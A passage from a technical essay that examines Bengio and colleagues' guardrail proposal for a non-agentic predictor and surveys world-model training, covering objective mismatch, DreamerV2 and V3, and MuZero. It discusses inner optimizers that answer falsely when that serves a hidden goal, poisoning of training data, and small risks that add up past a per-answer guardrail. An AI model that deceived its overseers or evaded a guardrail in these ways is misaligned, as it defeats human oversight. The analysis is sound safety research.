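The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In his talk, Bengio illustrated this with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough to beat a strong opponent, and a game takes about 100 such moves, a random player wins with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users through gradual influence, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is $10^{-20000}$. They call the figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

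But if the errors aren't independent, the fraction could be far larger. A single bad rule, such as treating every polite message as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one Predictor in 1,000 learned that rule, the dangerous fraction would be at least 1 in 1,000. Neural networks answer questions they haven't seen by learning general rules, so we should expect errors with a common cause.

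The paper's appendix gives a more detailed argument that dangerous Predictors become exponentially rarer as the number of independent ways a Predictor can differ from the posterior grows. Bengio and colleagues take this number to be roughly the number of possible queries, which is astronomically large. But a network can't vary in more independent ways than it has parameters, and in practice many of its answers change together. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalizes.

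Nobody has measured $R_{\text{shell}}$. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is small, but they call this a conjecture that they haven't established for specific scenarios, and they say that neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be computed directly in practice. They propose trying to refute the conjecture by searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large, but finding none would not prove that it is small. Sampling is also difficult, because a randomly drawn network almost never falls in the low-loss bands that matter most for deployment. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics to reach those bands.

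### Does training find them anyway?

Even if harmful Predictors are rare, training could still find one. Random play almost never wins at Go, yet MuZero's training finds strong policies because its signal favours them. Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariance removes this kind of signal, so training for accuracy would concentrate on the few Predictors that cause a particular harm only by accident.

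That makes a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ plausible but doesn't prove it. Gradient descent favours some solutions for reasons unrelated to their consequences, such as how easy they are to learn. If a rule like "polite messages are harmless" is easy to learn and fits most conversations, training will favour it even without any signal about harm. Bengio and colleagues allow for this with a term for accidental correlations. They suggest comparing networks with similar loss and testing whether anything available to the training process, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which networks are dangerous. If it does, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large.

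A more troubling possibility is that the network contains an inner optimizer, a part that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. Bengio and colleagues cite Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who described this risk in 2019. An inner optimizer might form because searching helps the network predict well, but its goal could differ from accuracy. The network might then give accurate answers in most cases and false answers when those served the inner optimizer's goal.

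Low loss does not rule this out. Suppose the loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior. One Predictor is slightly off everywhere, answering 0.501 where the posterior is 0.5, and has a loss of 0.000002. Another matches the posterior except on one question in a million, where the true chance of harm is 0.5 and it answers 0.01. Its loss is 0.0000016, so it is the better Predictor by this measure.

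Training on more questions about harm helps. If these make up 1% of the training questions and the second Predictor gives its false answer to all of them, its loss rises to 0.016. But if it gives the false answer to only one in 10,000 of them, its loss is again 0.0000016. The loss would be exactly zero only if the Predictor matched the posterior on every question, and then an inner optimizer could not affect its answers.

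Bengio and colleagues don't claim that low loss rules out inner optimizers, but they argue that a dangerous one would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which would place it in the rare set that the bound covers. They also expect the Explainer to expose many such optimizers, because its reasons are statements in ordinary language whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. But they concede that a network may encode beliefs it can't put into words, and that an optimizer might use those beliefs while giving coherent explanations.

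Another safeguard is that the Predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next, which prevents plans that depend on remembering earlier answers. But every copy of the Predictor has the same parameters, so a fixed rule such as "rate this company's requests as safe" would coordinate their answers without any memory.

LawZero says in its plain-language account that its training "does not produce a schemer". The paper makes a weaker claim, giving a probability that is small if the assumptions hold. Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. With enough computation the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor is also safe in the limit. This result does not cover a Predictor whose training stops earlier.

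### What a neutral prior and dataset leave open

Both results use the posterior as the standard of safety, so they depend on how good the posterior is. Bengio and colleagues ask for a broad, neutral prior, for example one that favours explanations with shorter descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Suppose two theories about an untested chemical fit all the data, and only one predicts that it is toxic. If the harmless theory takes 10 bits to write down and the toxic one takes 12, a prior that halves with each extra bit gives the harmless theory a probability of 0.8. In a language where the lengths are reversed, the harmless theory gets 0.2. More data would eventually show which theory is right, but a guardrail may have to estimate the risk before anyone has tested the chemical.

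Consequence-invariance doesn't test whether the prior is neutral, because it applies only to rearrangements that preserve the prior. If the prior gives one future a higher probability than another, the rule doesn't cover swapping them. The proof that the posterior is consequence-invariant would therefore also hold for a prior that somebody had skewed. Bengio and colleagues accept that the rule provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

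They also assume that nobody has chosen the data to produce a harmful effect. An audience member at Bengio's talk asked about poisoning, in which an attacker plants false text in the training data. Bengio answered that contextualization would record the text as a statement published on a website, not as a fact or an instruction. The paper calls this a partial defence, because an attacker might corrupt the contextualization itself or shift a large part of the dataset.

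Data can reflect someone's objective even without an attacker. A perfectly honest Predictor trained on the careful commuter's records would still output 0.5 where the true value is 0.6. Text can also pass on traits that its labels don't describe. Every requirement on the training signal can hold in such cases, because the requirements all take the dataset as given.

The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so it can miss small risks that add up. Suppose the probability of harm starts at 0.0001, and each of 1,000 answers raises its log-odds by 0.01, too little for the guardrail to block. If the increases add, the probability ends at about 0.69. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that the whole series of releases be safe under the exact posterior, and say that designers must check or assume this for each deployment.

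Much of the evidence has yet to be gathered. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described LawZero's work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The July paper lists as future work both tests of contextualization and bounds on $R_{\text{shell}}$ for specific threats.

### From planning experiments to leaving them to others

LawZero's position on experiments has changed since 2025. The 2025 proposal listed speeding up science, with the help of its experiment generator, as the first use for Scientist AI. In his talk that November, Bengio described a theoretical scientist that only tries to understand the data and plans no experiments, though he added that "we can use that later for planning experiments". By March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues had ruled out any experiments by the system and any channel through which a user could give it a drive to resolve uncertainty.

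The Predictor can have no goals and still help a user choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and the Predictor gives an experiment a 0.9 probability of success under the first and 0.2 under the second. A few lines of code can calculate that this experiment would yield 0.40 bits of information on average. Another experiment, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, would yield only 0.007 bits. The code would recommend the first experiment, using the Predictor only to supply the probabilities.

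Bengio and colleagues accept this division of labour in the July paper. They answer the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments and gather information by saying that people or the surrounding code can do so under explicit rules. The Predictor could use the results of a search or simulation to answer the current question, but its training could not reward it for using requests for searches or simulations to steer the world. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, it should be judged by how much it lowers the prediction loss.

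A predictor that never experiments may have trouble telling causes from correlations. For example, umbrellas and wet streets go together, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make the streets wet. Records of other people's experiments can supply the missing evidence, and Bengio and colleagues expect the dataset to include medical studies and replicated measurements. The Predictor would then depend on which experiments those people chose to run.

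## What accuracy-only training costs in performance

Consequence-invariance forbids developers from training a predictor on how useful its answers turn out to be. This can reduce performance on tasks such as making a robot walk, because an accurate model doesn't always lead to good decisions. The reduction is small when the model is flexible enough to match its environment in every state the planner reaches. It can be large when the model is too simple, and more intensive search by the planner can increase it.

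### Better predictions without better control

The most accurate crude model of the bus led the first passenger to the wrong choice. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in simulated machines. They call it objective mismatch, because the system solves two separate problems:

$$\text{model: } \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\quad \text{planner: } \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{t+T} r(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

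Training chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded next states $s'_i$ as probable as possible. The planner then looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Only the planner uses the reward $r$.

Lambert and colleagues used PETS, a 2018 method that trains neural networks to predict the next state and uses them to plan. They collected 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a running cheetah. For each model, they compared the planner's average reward over ten trials with the model's log likelihood on three kinds of data: recordings of expert control, recordings of PETS's own attempts, and samples from the whole range of states and actions.

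Models that assigned a higher likelihood to the expert recordings tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter. Likelihood on the samples from the whole range had no clear relationship to reward. This makes sense because a model can raise its likelihood on those samples by learning how the pole swings in positions that it never reaches under a good controller.

Some of the mismatch came from how accuracy was measured. Likelihood computed on continuous stretches of a recording tracked reward more closely than likelihood computed on shuffled single steps, although the improvement for the cart was slight. A planner needs predictions that stay accurate over many steps, and a test on single steps can miss errors that build up.

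Lower loss did not always mean higher reward during training, either. When PETS's probabilistic models were trained on cart data from the whole range of states, the reward obtained with them peaked and then fell, while their loss on held-out data was still improving slowly after 500 passes through the training set. Choosing the model with the lowest loss would therefore have meant using one that was worse for control than an earlier version.

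Lambert and colleagues then deliberately looked for a bad model, starting with a cart model that earned a reward of 176 out of a maximum of about 180. They searched for changes to its last layer alone, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, and heavily penalized any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned controls stayed much the same except around the 25th step, where a small change in the model was enough to make the attempt fail.

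This proves that a model can be accurate and still useless to its planner, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces such a model. The search found the bad model because it used the reward, which training for accuracy ignores.

### Re-weighting the loss

Lambert and colleagues tried to remedy this by making errors count more where the task needs accuracy. They measured the distance $d^*$ from each training example to the nearest point on an expert's path, then multiplied the example's loss by a weight proportional to $e^{-d^*}$. On the cart, this raised the average reward when there was little training data, but results became more variable with larger datasets. Training only on examples very close to the expert's path also hurt performance, because the controller sometimes strayed into states the model hadn't learned to predict.

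Lambert and colleagues point out that the method requires the best path in advance, and anyone who already has that path has much less need of a planner. Weighting examples by their reward would avoid this requirement, but they expected it to work badly. For a robot that has to reach a target, it would make the model accurate near the target but less accurate along the way there.

Re-weighting also brings the objective into the loss, but it distorts the model less than doubling the errors on rainy days did. The weights depend on the state and the action, not on what happens next, so a network with enough capacity would still learn the true probabilities in every situation with a positive weight. A small network would be accurate near the expert's path and poor elsewhere. The objective would affect which situations it models well, without biasing its predictions toward particular outcomes.

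### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

Model errors that average to zero can be harmless until a planner uses the model to choose between options. Suppose a delivery driver has a familiar route worth 12 points and many unfamiliar routes worth 8 points each. The model predicts the familiar route's value correctly. Its estimates for the unfamiliar routes are right on average, but they have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points.

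An unfamiliar route looks better than the familiar one if the model overrates it by more than 4 points, which happens for about 2.3% of them. With 10 unfamiliar routes to compare, the chance that at least one looks better is 21%. With 100, it is 90%. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the planner picks the route with the highest predicted score, so more routes give it more chances to pick one that the model has overrated.

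Real errors are rarely independent, so the exact numbers will differ. The standard guarantee for accuracy-trained models gets weaker in the same circumstances, however. The bound on value error given earlier applied to the policy that collected the data. For any other policy, Wei and colleagues give a version with a second term:

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

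Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is a limit on how far the new policy's action probabilities diverge from the old policy's in any state. If the planner chooses an action that the old policy never took, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Yet a planner is useful mainly because it can choose better actions than the agent took before.

One defence is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which Wei and colleagues list among the usual methods for planning from a fixed dataset. If the driver's planner takes 4 points off every unfamiliar route, the chance that it chooses one of 100 bad routes falls from 90% to 0.3%. But the penalty also makes the planner reject more good routes that are unfamiliar. If a single unfamiliar route were really worth 15 points, the planner would choose it over the familiar one 93% of the time without the penalty but only 31% with it.

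This defence requires an estimate of where the model is uncertain, but it doesn't require the reward in the model's loss. Training a model to predict several steps ahead, another method in the survey by Wei and colleagues, doesn't require it either. Adding the objective to the loss doesn't remove the problem. MuZero's model made its largest errors on actions its policy rarely took, and its scores in two Atari games fell when it searched for much longer.

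### A case where separation is free

In one classical problem from control engineering, separating the estimate from the objective costs nothing. Suppose a ship is an unknown distance $x$ off course, and the captain has noisy instruments. A steering correction $u$ moves the ship to $x+u$. The captain loses $(x+u)^2$ points for ending up off course and $\rho u^2$ for the effort, where $\rho$ sets how much effort matters. If $\hat{x}$ is the average of $x$ given the readings, the expected loss is

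$$(\hat{x}+u)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x) + \rho u^2$$

The variance doesn't contain $u$, so the captain can't change it. The best correction is $u = -\hat{x}/(1+\rho)$, which uses only the estimate $\hat{x}$. The estimate doesn't depend on $\rho$, so a captain who is saving fuel can use the same navigator as one who isn't.

The result extends to many steps if the motion and the readings are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic. The best controller then takes the most accurate estimate of the state and acts as if that estimate were exact. This is the separation principle of linear-quadratic control.

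The principle assumes that the engineer already knows the equations of motion, so it doesn't cover a model that has learned the wrong ones. It also assumes that penalties grow with the square of the error. If there are rocks on one side of the course, the captain should leave a margin that depends on how uncertain the position estimate is. But the navigator can report the range of likely positions without knowing about the rocks, so separate training still works if the forecast is a full probability distribution rather than a single number.

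### Estimate first or train for the decision?

Operations researchers have compared the two kinds of training for single decisions. Estimate-then-optimize fits a model by maximum likelihood, then chooses the best decision under that model. Integrated estimation-optimization, a form of decision-focused training, picks the parameters whose decisions would have performed best on the recorded data.

For example, a missed sale costs a baker nine times as much as an unsold loaf, so the best daily order is enough to meet demand on 90% of days. The baker's model treats demand as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 loaves, so only the average has to be learned. Under this model, the best order is 12.8 loaves above the average.

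If the standard deviation really is 10, training for accuracy is better. It takes the average of all recorded days and adds 12.8. Decision-focused training in effect looks for the order that would have been enough on 90% of the recorded days. That order depends on the few busiest days, so it varies more from one set of records to another. With many records, its variance and the expected loss from ordering the wrong amount are both about 2.9 times as large as with accuracy training.

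Now suppose the standard deviation is really 30 and the true average is 100. With plenty of records, the two methods settle on these answers:

| | Forecast of average demand | Order | Days with enough bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 100 | 112.8 | 67% |
| Trained for the decision | 125.6 | 138.4 | 90% |
| The truth | 100 | 138.4 | 90% |

Decision-focused training produces the right order because the model learns a wrong average that makes up for its wrong standard deviation. This correction works only for this baker. A café that loses as much from an unsold loaf as from a missed sale should order 100 loaves, but would order 125.6 if it used the same model.

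Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that the pattern is general. If the model can represent the true distribution, then with enough data estimate-then-optimize has lower regret (the extra expected cost compared with the best possible decision) than the other two methods. It is also no more likely than they are to exceed any given level of regret. This is because estimate-then-optimize fits its parameters by maximum likelihood, and under standard conditions no other regular method estimates them with less variance in large samples.

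If the model can't represent the truth, the ranking of the methods reverses. As the data grows, the regret of estimate-then-optimize settles at a level at least as high as that of the integrated method. A third method, which skips the model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the records, does best in this case, although it does worst when the model is right.

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, had already found an advantage for separate training in problems with linear costs, such as choosing a route when travel times depend on the traffic. How large it is depends on $\alpha$, which is higher when near-ties between the best options are rarer. With $n$ records and a model class that contains the truth, their bounds on regret shrink as

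$$n^{-(1+\alpha)/2} \;\text{ for separate training}, \qquad n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)} \;\text{ for decision-focused training},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If $\alpha$ is 0, the two rates are the same. If $\alpha$ is 1, which they consider typical of many problems, the rates are $1/n$ and $1/n^{2/3}$. Going from 1,000 records to 8,000 would then cut the regret by a factor of eight with separate training and by a factor of four with decision-focused training.

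The gap can be explained with a problem in which the model has to learn only a threshold, below which acting is better than not acting and above which it isn't. Decision-focused training can't distinguish two thresholds that fall between the same two neighbouring records, because both lead to the same decision on every record. Least squares can, because it uses the size of every recorded cost. In 500 simulated repetitions, the measured exponents were −1.02 for least squares and −0.67 for decision-focused training, close to the predicted −1 and −2/3.

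### Models that are only slightly wrong

Almost every real model is at least slightly wrong, so Elmachtoub and colleagues' 2023 result would almost always favour training for the decision once there is enough data, but the amount needed can be large. Suppose the standard deviation of the baker's demand is 11 loaves instead of 10. Training for accuracy makes the order about 1.3 loaves too small, but because it has lower variance, it still gives better orders on average until the baker has about 140 days of records. If the true standard deviation is 10.5, training for the decision becomes better after about 520 days.

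*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with limited data, decision-focused training makes large regrets less likely when the model is wrong enough, while separate training can make them less likely when the model is nearly right. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's error with the random error from having only $n$ records, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Separate training performs best if the model's error is much smaller than the random error, and worst if it is much larger. When the two errors are about equal, separate training has the largest bias and the smallest variance, and which method performs best depends on the problem.

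The direction of the error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that an error barely reduces performance if slightly adjusting the model's parameters could produce the same change in the distribution. For the baker, such an error would be a shift in average demand, which the model can learn.

These theorems cover single decisions made from independent records. The 2023 theorem also assumes that the model has no more parameters than the decision has dimensions. This rules out large neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can lead to the same decision. The theorems therefore explain the trade-off well, but they can't be used to calculate its size for a world model that plans hundreds of steps ahead.

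### How far separately trained models reach

Two systems from 2025 show that a model can produce useful behaviour even when rewards are left out of its first stage of training. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft system described earlier, used rewards only once its developers were ready to train a policy. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on video without rewards and only later used it for robot planning. Neither result shows how much performance was lost by separating the model's training from the objective. Measuring that would require a second model of the same size, trained on the same recordings with the objective in its loss and tested with the same planner.

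Keeping rewards out of the loss doesn't make a model equally good at every task. Lambert and colleagues trained a model on data from a cart controlled to stay at the centre of its track. They then changed the reward so that the cart had to go somewhere else, without retraining the model. Control worked for targets near the centre but got worse for those further away, because the original task had kept the cart near the centre and most of the training data came from there.

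In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues for one general model of how the world changes, which many agents could use for many tasks. Yang considers it wasteful to learn a new model for each task because the same physical laws apply to all of them. The proposed system has separate components for dynamics, rewards and the distribution of realistic tasks. In robotics, for example, a video model can predict the result of an action, and a vision-language model can classify the predicted result as a success or failure.

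In Yang's proposal, agents trained inside the model occasionally act in the real world, and the model is then trained on their experience. The reward can therefore influence which data the dynamics model learns from next, even though it isn't part of the model's loss. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* counts this as a benefit, because agents gather data in the situations that matter most for decisions. It also judges world models by the quality of the decisions they make possible. A developer who trains ten models for accuracy and keeps the one whose agent earns the most reward is applying that standard, and is using the objective to choose the model.

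### Do larger models weaken the pressure?

The best evidence that they do comes from an experiment by Hu and colleagues. A program had to find the shortest path across a five-by-five grid with 40 connections. The length of each connection depended on five observed features in a complicated way. They compared least squares with SPO+, a substitute for the decision-focused loss, which is too hard to minimize directly. They used up to 1,000 records and repeated the test 50 times with each of three kinds of model.

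A simple linear model couldn't represent the costs, and with it decision-focused training clearly did better than least squares, although its paths could still be poor. With a model that had exactly the right terms, least squares could do better. The third model was a flexible kernel model, which can approximate complicated functions without having their formula. When it was trained with least squares, its regret fell towards zero and was only slightly higher than that of the exactly right model. It did worse with decision-focused training. Here, making the model more flexible helped more than training it for the decision, and it removed the advantage of decision-focused training.

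Larger world models should also weaken the case for training on the objective, but only if their size lets them fit the situations a planner will meet. If a model can't represent some part of the environment, collecting more data reduces the random error but not the error caused by that limitation, and the case for training on the objective gets stronger. More computing power also lets a planner compare more plans, so it can find smaller and rarer mistakes in the model.

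The pressure can return even with a method designed to work with any model. Wei and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Haghgoo and colleagues that corrects the planner's estimates instead of the model. If a sequence of events has probability $P$ in reality and $Q$ in the model, the method multiplies its reward by $P/Q$, so sequences that the model makes too likely count for less. The corrected average is right as long as the model gives some probability to every sequence that can happen and earn a reward. But the estimates can vary wildly over long sequences, because $P/Q$ is a product of one ratio per step.

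To reduce this variation, Haghgoo and colleagues trained the model towards probabilities proportional to $P$ times the reward. Suppose an ordinary day has a probability of 0.9 and earns 1 point, and a lucky day has a probability of 0.1 and earns 11. The average is 2 points. The method's ideal model gives the lucky day a probability of $1.1/2.0 = 0.55$. Every corrected reward is then exactly 2, so the planner's estimate has no random error, even though the model predicts a lucky day more often than an ordinary one.

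Such a distortion may be worthwhile for a small model with one fixed task, such as one in a robot vacuum cleaner, which has little use for an unbiased view of the world. A large model that serves many users benefits less, because it has less error to make up for and every new objective would need a different distortion. Hu and colleagues add that people can read an accurate forecast, question it and reuse it when the constraints change. The reason to put the objective back into the loss is therefore strongest for small, specialized systems and weaker for general ones, as long as accuracy keeps improving in the situations planners consider.

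## How gradients carry the objective into the model

A developer can describe a system as having a separate world model and still train that model on the objective. The parts that predict rewards or choose actions usually connect to the world model, and their gradients flow back into it through those connections. The objective can enter in four common ways: through a reward or value predictor that shares layers with the model, through a weight on the prediction loss, through a policy that learns from the model's imagined futures, and through later fine-tuning on task success.

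A stop-gradient blocks these gradients but still passes numbers forward as constants, so the objective can still influence the model if a number computed from it appears in the model's own loss.

### Shared layers

DreamerV3, the predecessor of the Minecraft system Dreamer 4, is a good example of shared layers. As Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, an encoder compresses each image into a hidden state, and a sequence model predicts the next hidden state. Smaller networks called heads then use the hidden state to redraw the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues. Their loss at one step is

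$$-\ln p(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the hidden state, $x_t$ the image, $r_t$ the reward and $c_t$ whether the episode continues. The gradient of the reward term changes the reward head, then passes through $s_t$ and changes the encoder and the sequence model as well.

Suppose the commuter's model can keep only one number about each morning but has to reconstruct both wind speed and rainfall. The two vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. The average squared error is 1 if the model keeps the wind speed and 4 if it keeps the rainfall, so training for accuracy keeps the wind speed.

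Now add a head that predicts the commuter's points, which equal minus the rainfall, and multiply its squared error by $\beta$. Keeping the wind speed has a total loss of $1+\beta$, while keeping the rainfall still has a loss of 4. Once $\beta$ exceeds 3, the model switches to rainfall. (In a linear model, no mixture of the two does better.)

A stop-gradient between the hidden state and the head would make the model keep the wind speed for any value of $\beta$. The head would still train on points, but it could only predict their average, because wind speed carries no information about rainfall here. If the model had room for two numbers, it would keep both wind speed and rainfall, and the reward gradient would not change what it keeps.

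### Turning the gradients off

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks while stopping one set of gradients from reaching the model's hidden state. One version blocked the reward and value gradients, and another blocked the gradients from reconstructing the image. Performance depended mostly on the image gradients. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also reported that the reward and value gradients helped on some of the tasks.

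The published results for DreamerV3 are learning curves, but a similar test of DreamerV2 has exact scores. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) trained agents on 55 Atari games. They divided each game's score by the human world record, capped the result at 1 and averaged over the games. They also counted the games on which each change helped or hurt, treating differences within 5% as ties.

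| Version of DreamerV2 | Average score | Games improved | Games tied | Games worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | | | |
| Without reward gradients | 0.24 | 15 | 18 | 22 |
| Without image gradients | 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 51 |

Some games improved without the reward gradients, so Hafner and colleagues suggest that a representation less specific to past rewards may generalize better to new situations.

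But the result depends on how the scores are averaged. Without reward gradients, the mean of the uncapped scores falls from 11.33 times a professional gamer's score to 6.18 times. A few games where the gamer scored poorly account for much of that mean, so the reward gradients may have made a large difference on a handful of games.

The reward gradient may also have been too weak to have much effect on what the model represented. At each step, DreamerV2's image loss adds up errors over 4,096 pixels, while its reward loss has only one term. In Video Pinball, where DreamerV2 did worse than older methods, the ball occupies a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the image loss did little to make the model represent it. A stronger reward gradient might have done so, possibly at the expense of something else in the image.

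In DreamerV2, value and policy gradients never reach the hidden state, so the version without image gradients, which scored very low, had to learn almost everything from rewards and the ends of episodes. MuZero also trains its hidden state to predict values and the actions its search chooses. It plays Atari games well without reconstructing images, so DreamerV2's low score doesn't show that a model needs to reconstruct them.

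Each agent in these tests also collected its own data, so even the version without reward gradients learned from games played by a policy trained to score points.

### Adding accuracy to MuZero's loss

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) kept MuZero's loss and added losses that don't contain the reward. One version learned to reconstruct future images, another used a contrastive loss to learn to tell a real future frame from an unrelated one, and a third, self-predictive version learned to predict its own future hidden states.

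MuZero agents trained on 500 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new layouts, and were tested on unseen levels. With scores scaled from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest), plain MuZero averaged 0.50. Adding an image reconstruction loss raised this to 0.57, a contrastive loss to 0.63 and a self-prediction loss to 0.64. The added losses helped little when the agents had only 10 training levels, but a lot when they had at least 100. Agents with an added loss also generally did better on unseen levels than plain agents with the same training score.

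Anand and colleagues then trained a decoder to examine what plain MuZero's hidden states contained, using a stop-gradient so the decoder couldn't change those states. This avoids the problem with Guei and colleagues' decoders, whose loss also trained the hidden states. In the game Chaser, plain MuZero's hidden states contained the character's exact position at the current step, but its predictions several steps ahead did not. The version trained to redraw images could predict the position across several steps.

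An agent presumably needs to know where its own character will be, so this is probably not one of the harmless omissions that value equivalence allows. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex games, even the task-relevant dynamics may be hard to learn from reward alone. Their comparison consists of pictures from only two games, and a decoder can miss information that the hidden state contains in another form. Still, this is one of the few tests of the model's predictions rather than its score.

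The result was different on new tasks, where adding the image loss changed MuZero's success rate by less than two percentage points. Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on 10 of them, MuZero succeeded in 26.5% of attempts at unseen tasks without the image loss and 25.0% with it. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded in 17.7% without the image loss and 18.5% with it.

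If the reward gradients had made the model too specialized, adding an accuracy loss might have helped here. Anand and colleagues suggest that MuZero may over-represent features that matter for its training tasks, but they also point out that those tasks biased its data. The agent also had to work out what the new task was, and it couldn't learn from an accurate model of a robot arm whether to open a drawer or press a button. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

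### Weights and targets

When a developer multiplies a prediction loss by a weight, the objective can enter without any shared layers. Take the forecaster whose errors on rainy days count double. At the correct forecast of $q = 0.6$, the slope of the expected loss is

$$-\frac{2 \times 0.6}{0.6} + \frac{0.4}{0.4} = -1$$

so gradient descent raises the forecast towards the 0.75 found earlier.

The weight could come from a value network instead of a fixed rule. Without a stop-gradient on the weight, training could then lower the loss by changing the value network to give less weight to days that are hard to predict. A stop-gradient prevents this. The weight still multiplies the loss, so if the value network gives rainy days a weight of 2, the forecast still ends up at 0.75.

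Training targets can also carry the objective into the model, even when no gradient passes through them. MuZero's loss already treats the search's visit shares as constants, so putting a stop-gradient on them would change nothing. Bengio and colleagues suggest placing a stop-gradient between the future and the past. This would block one path for gradients, but developers would also have to check that no target or weight on the other side depends on the objective.

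### Policies that learn through the model

A system can improve its policy by calculating how a small change in an action would change the predicted reward. This calculation passes through the world model. If training can update the model's parameters as well as the policy's, training can raise the predicted reward by making the model's predictions wrong.

Suppose a cart has to stop 10 metres away. The model predicts that a push of strength $a$ moves the cart $\phi a$ metres, and $\phi = 1$ is correct. The predicted score is $-(\phi a - 10)^2$. The policy currently pushes with strength 8, for a score of −4. The two slopes are

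$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a} = -2(\phi a - 10)\phi = 4, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial \phi} = -2(\phi a - 10)a = 32.$$

Raising the push to 10 would move the real cart to its target. Raising the model parameter $\phi$ to 1.25 would also give a perfect predicted score, but the real cart would still stop at 8 metres. The slope for $\phi$ is eight times as large as the slope for the push, so ordinary gradient descent on both would mostly change the model.

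Hafner and colleagues prevent this in DreamerV2 by holding the world model fixed while the policy learns. The developer has to freeze $\phi$ but let the gradient pass through the prediction to the action. A stop-gradient on the predicted position wouldn't work, because it would block that gradient too.

DreamerV2 learned simulated robot control by passing gradients back through its world model. For Atari, it used Reinforce, which makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected and doesn't need gradients through the model. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for both kinds of task.

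*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a system in which a robot policy is trained inside a large image-generating model, itself trained on recordings of real robots, while a smaller model supplies the gradients. This is meant to keep the gradients stable, but it also means that the policy's loss is never backpropagated through the large model.

Freezing the model closes this entry point, but the data route stays open if the policy goes on to collect new recordings.

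### Fine-tuning on success

Developers often train a predictor on a large dataset first and later fine-tune it for a task. The world decides whether an attempt succeeds, so there is no slope to follow from success back to the model. Reinforce gets around this by multiplying the gradient of the output's log probability by the success $R$:

$$R\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the model's output, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The formula has the form of a weighted log loss, with the model's own output in place of an observed event. This kind of fine-tuning could have produced the city forecaster that learned to publish 0.9 when the chance of rain was 0.6, with $R$ counting the people who stayed dry.

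A stop-gradient on $R$ would again change nothing. The developer could instead freeze the original forecaster and fine-tune only a new head on top of it. This keeps the original forecast at 0.6, so anyone who can read it still gets an undistorted forecast. But the new head can learn to turn 0.6 into 0.9 before publication, so the whole system would steer people as before.

Dreamer 4 also needed to recognize success, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that its reward model could do so even in imagined scenes. Adding a reward model can change the original model's predictions, depending on which layers the developers let its training update.

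Anand and colleagues fine-tuned their Meta-World agents on the unseen tasks. Plain MuZero reached a success rate of 94.1% after pretraining on 10 tasks and 76.7% after pretraining on 45. With the image loss, the rates were 97.5% and 81.7%, but it gave no advantage on a measure that also counted how quickly the agents learned. These rates measure only success on the new tasks, so we can't tell from them whether fine-tuning made the model's predictions about anything else worse.

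### A model trained to be optimistic

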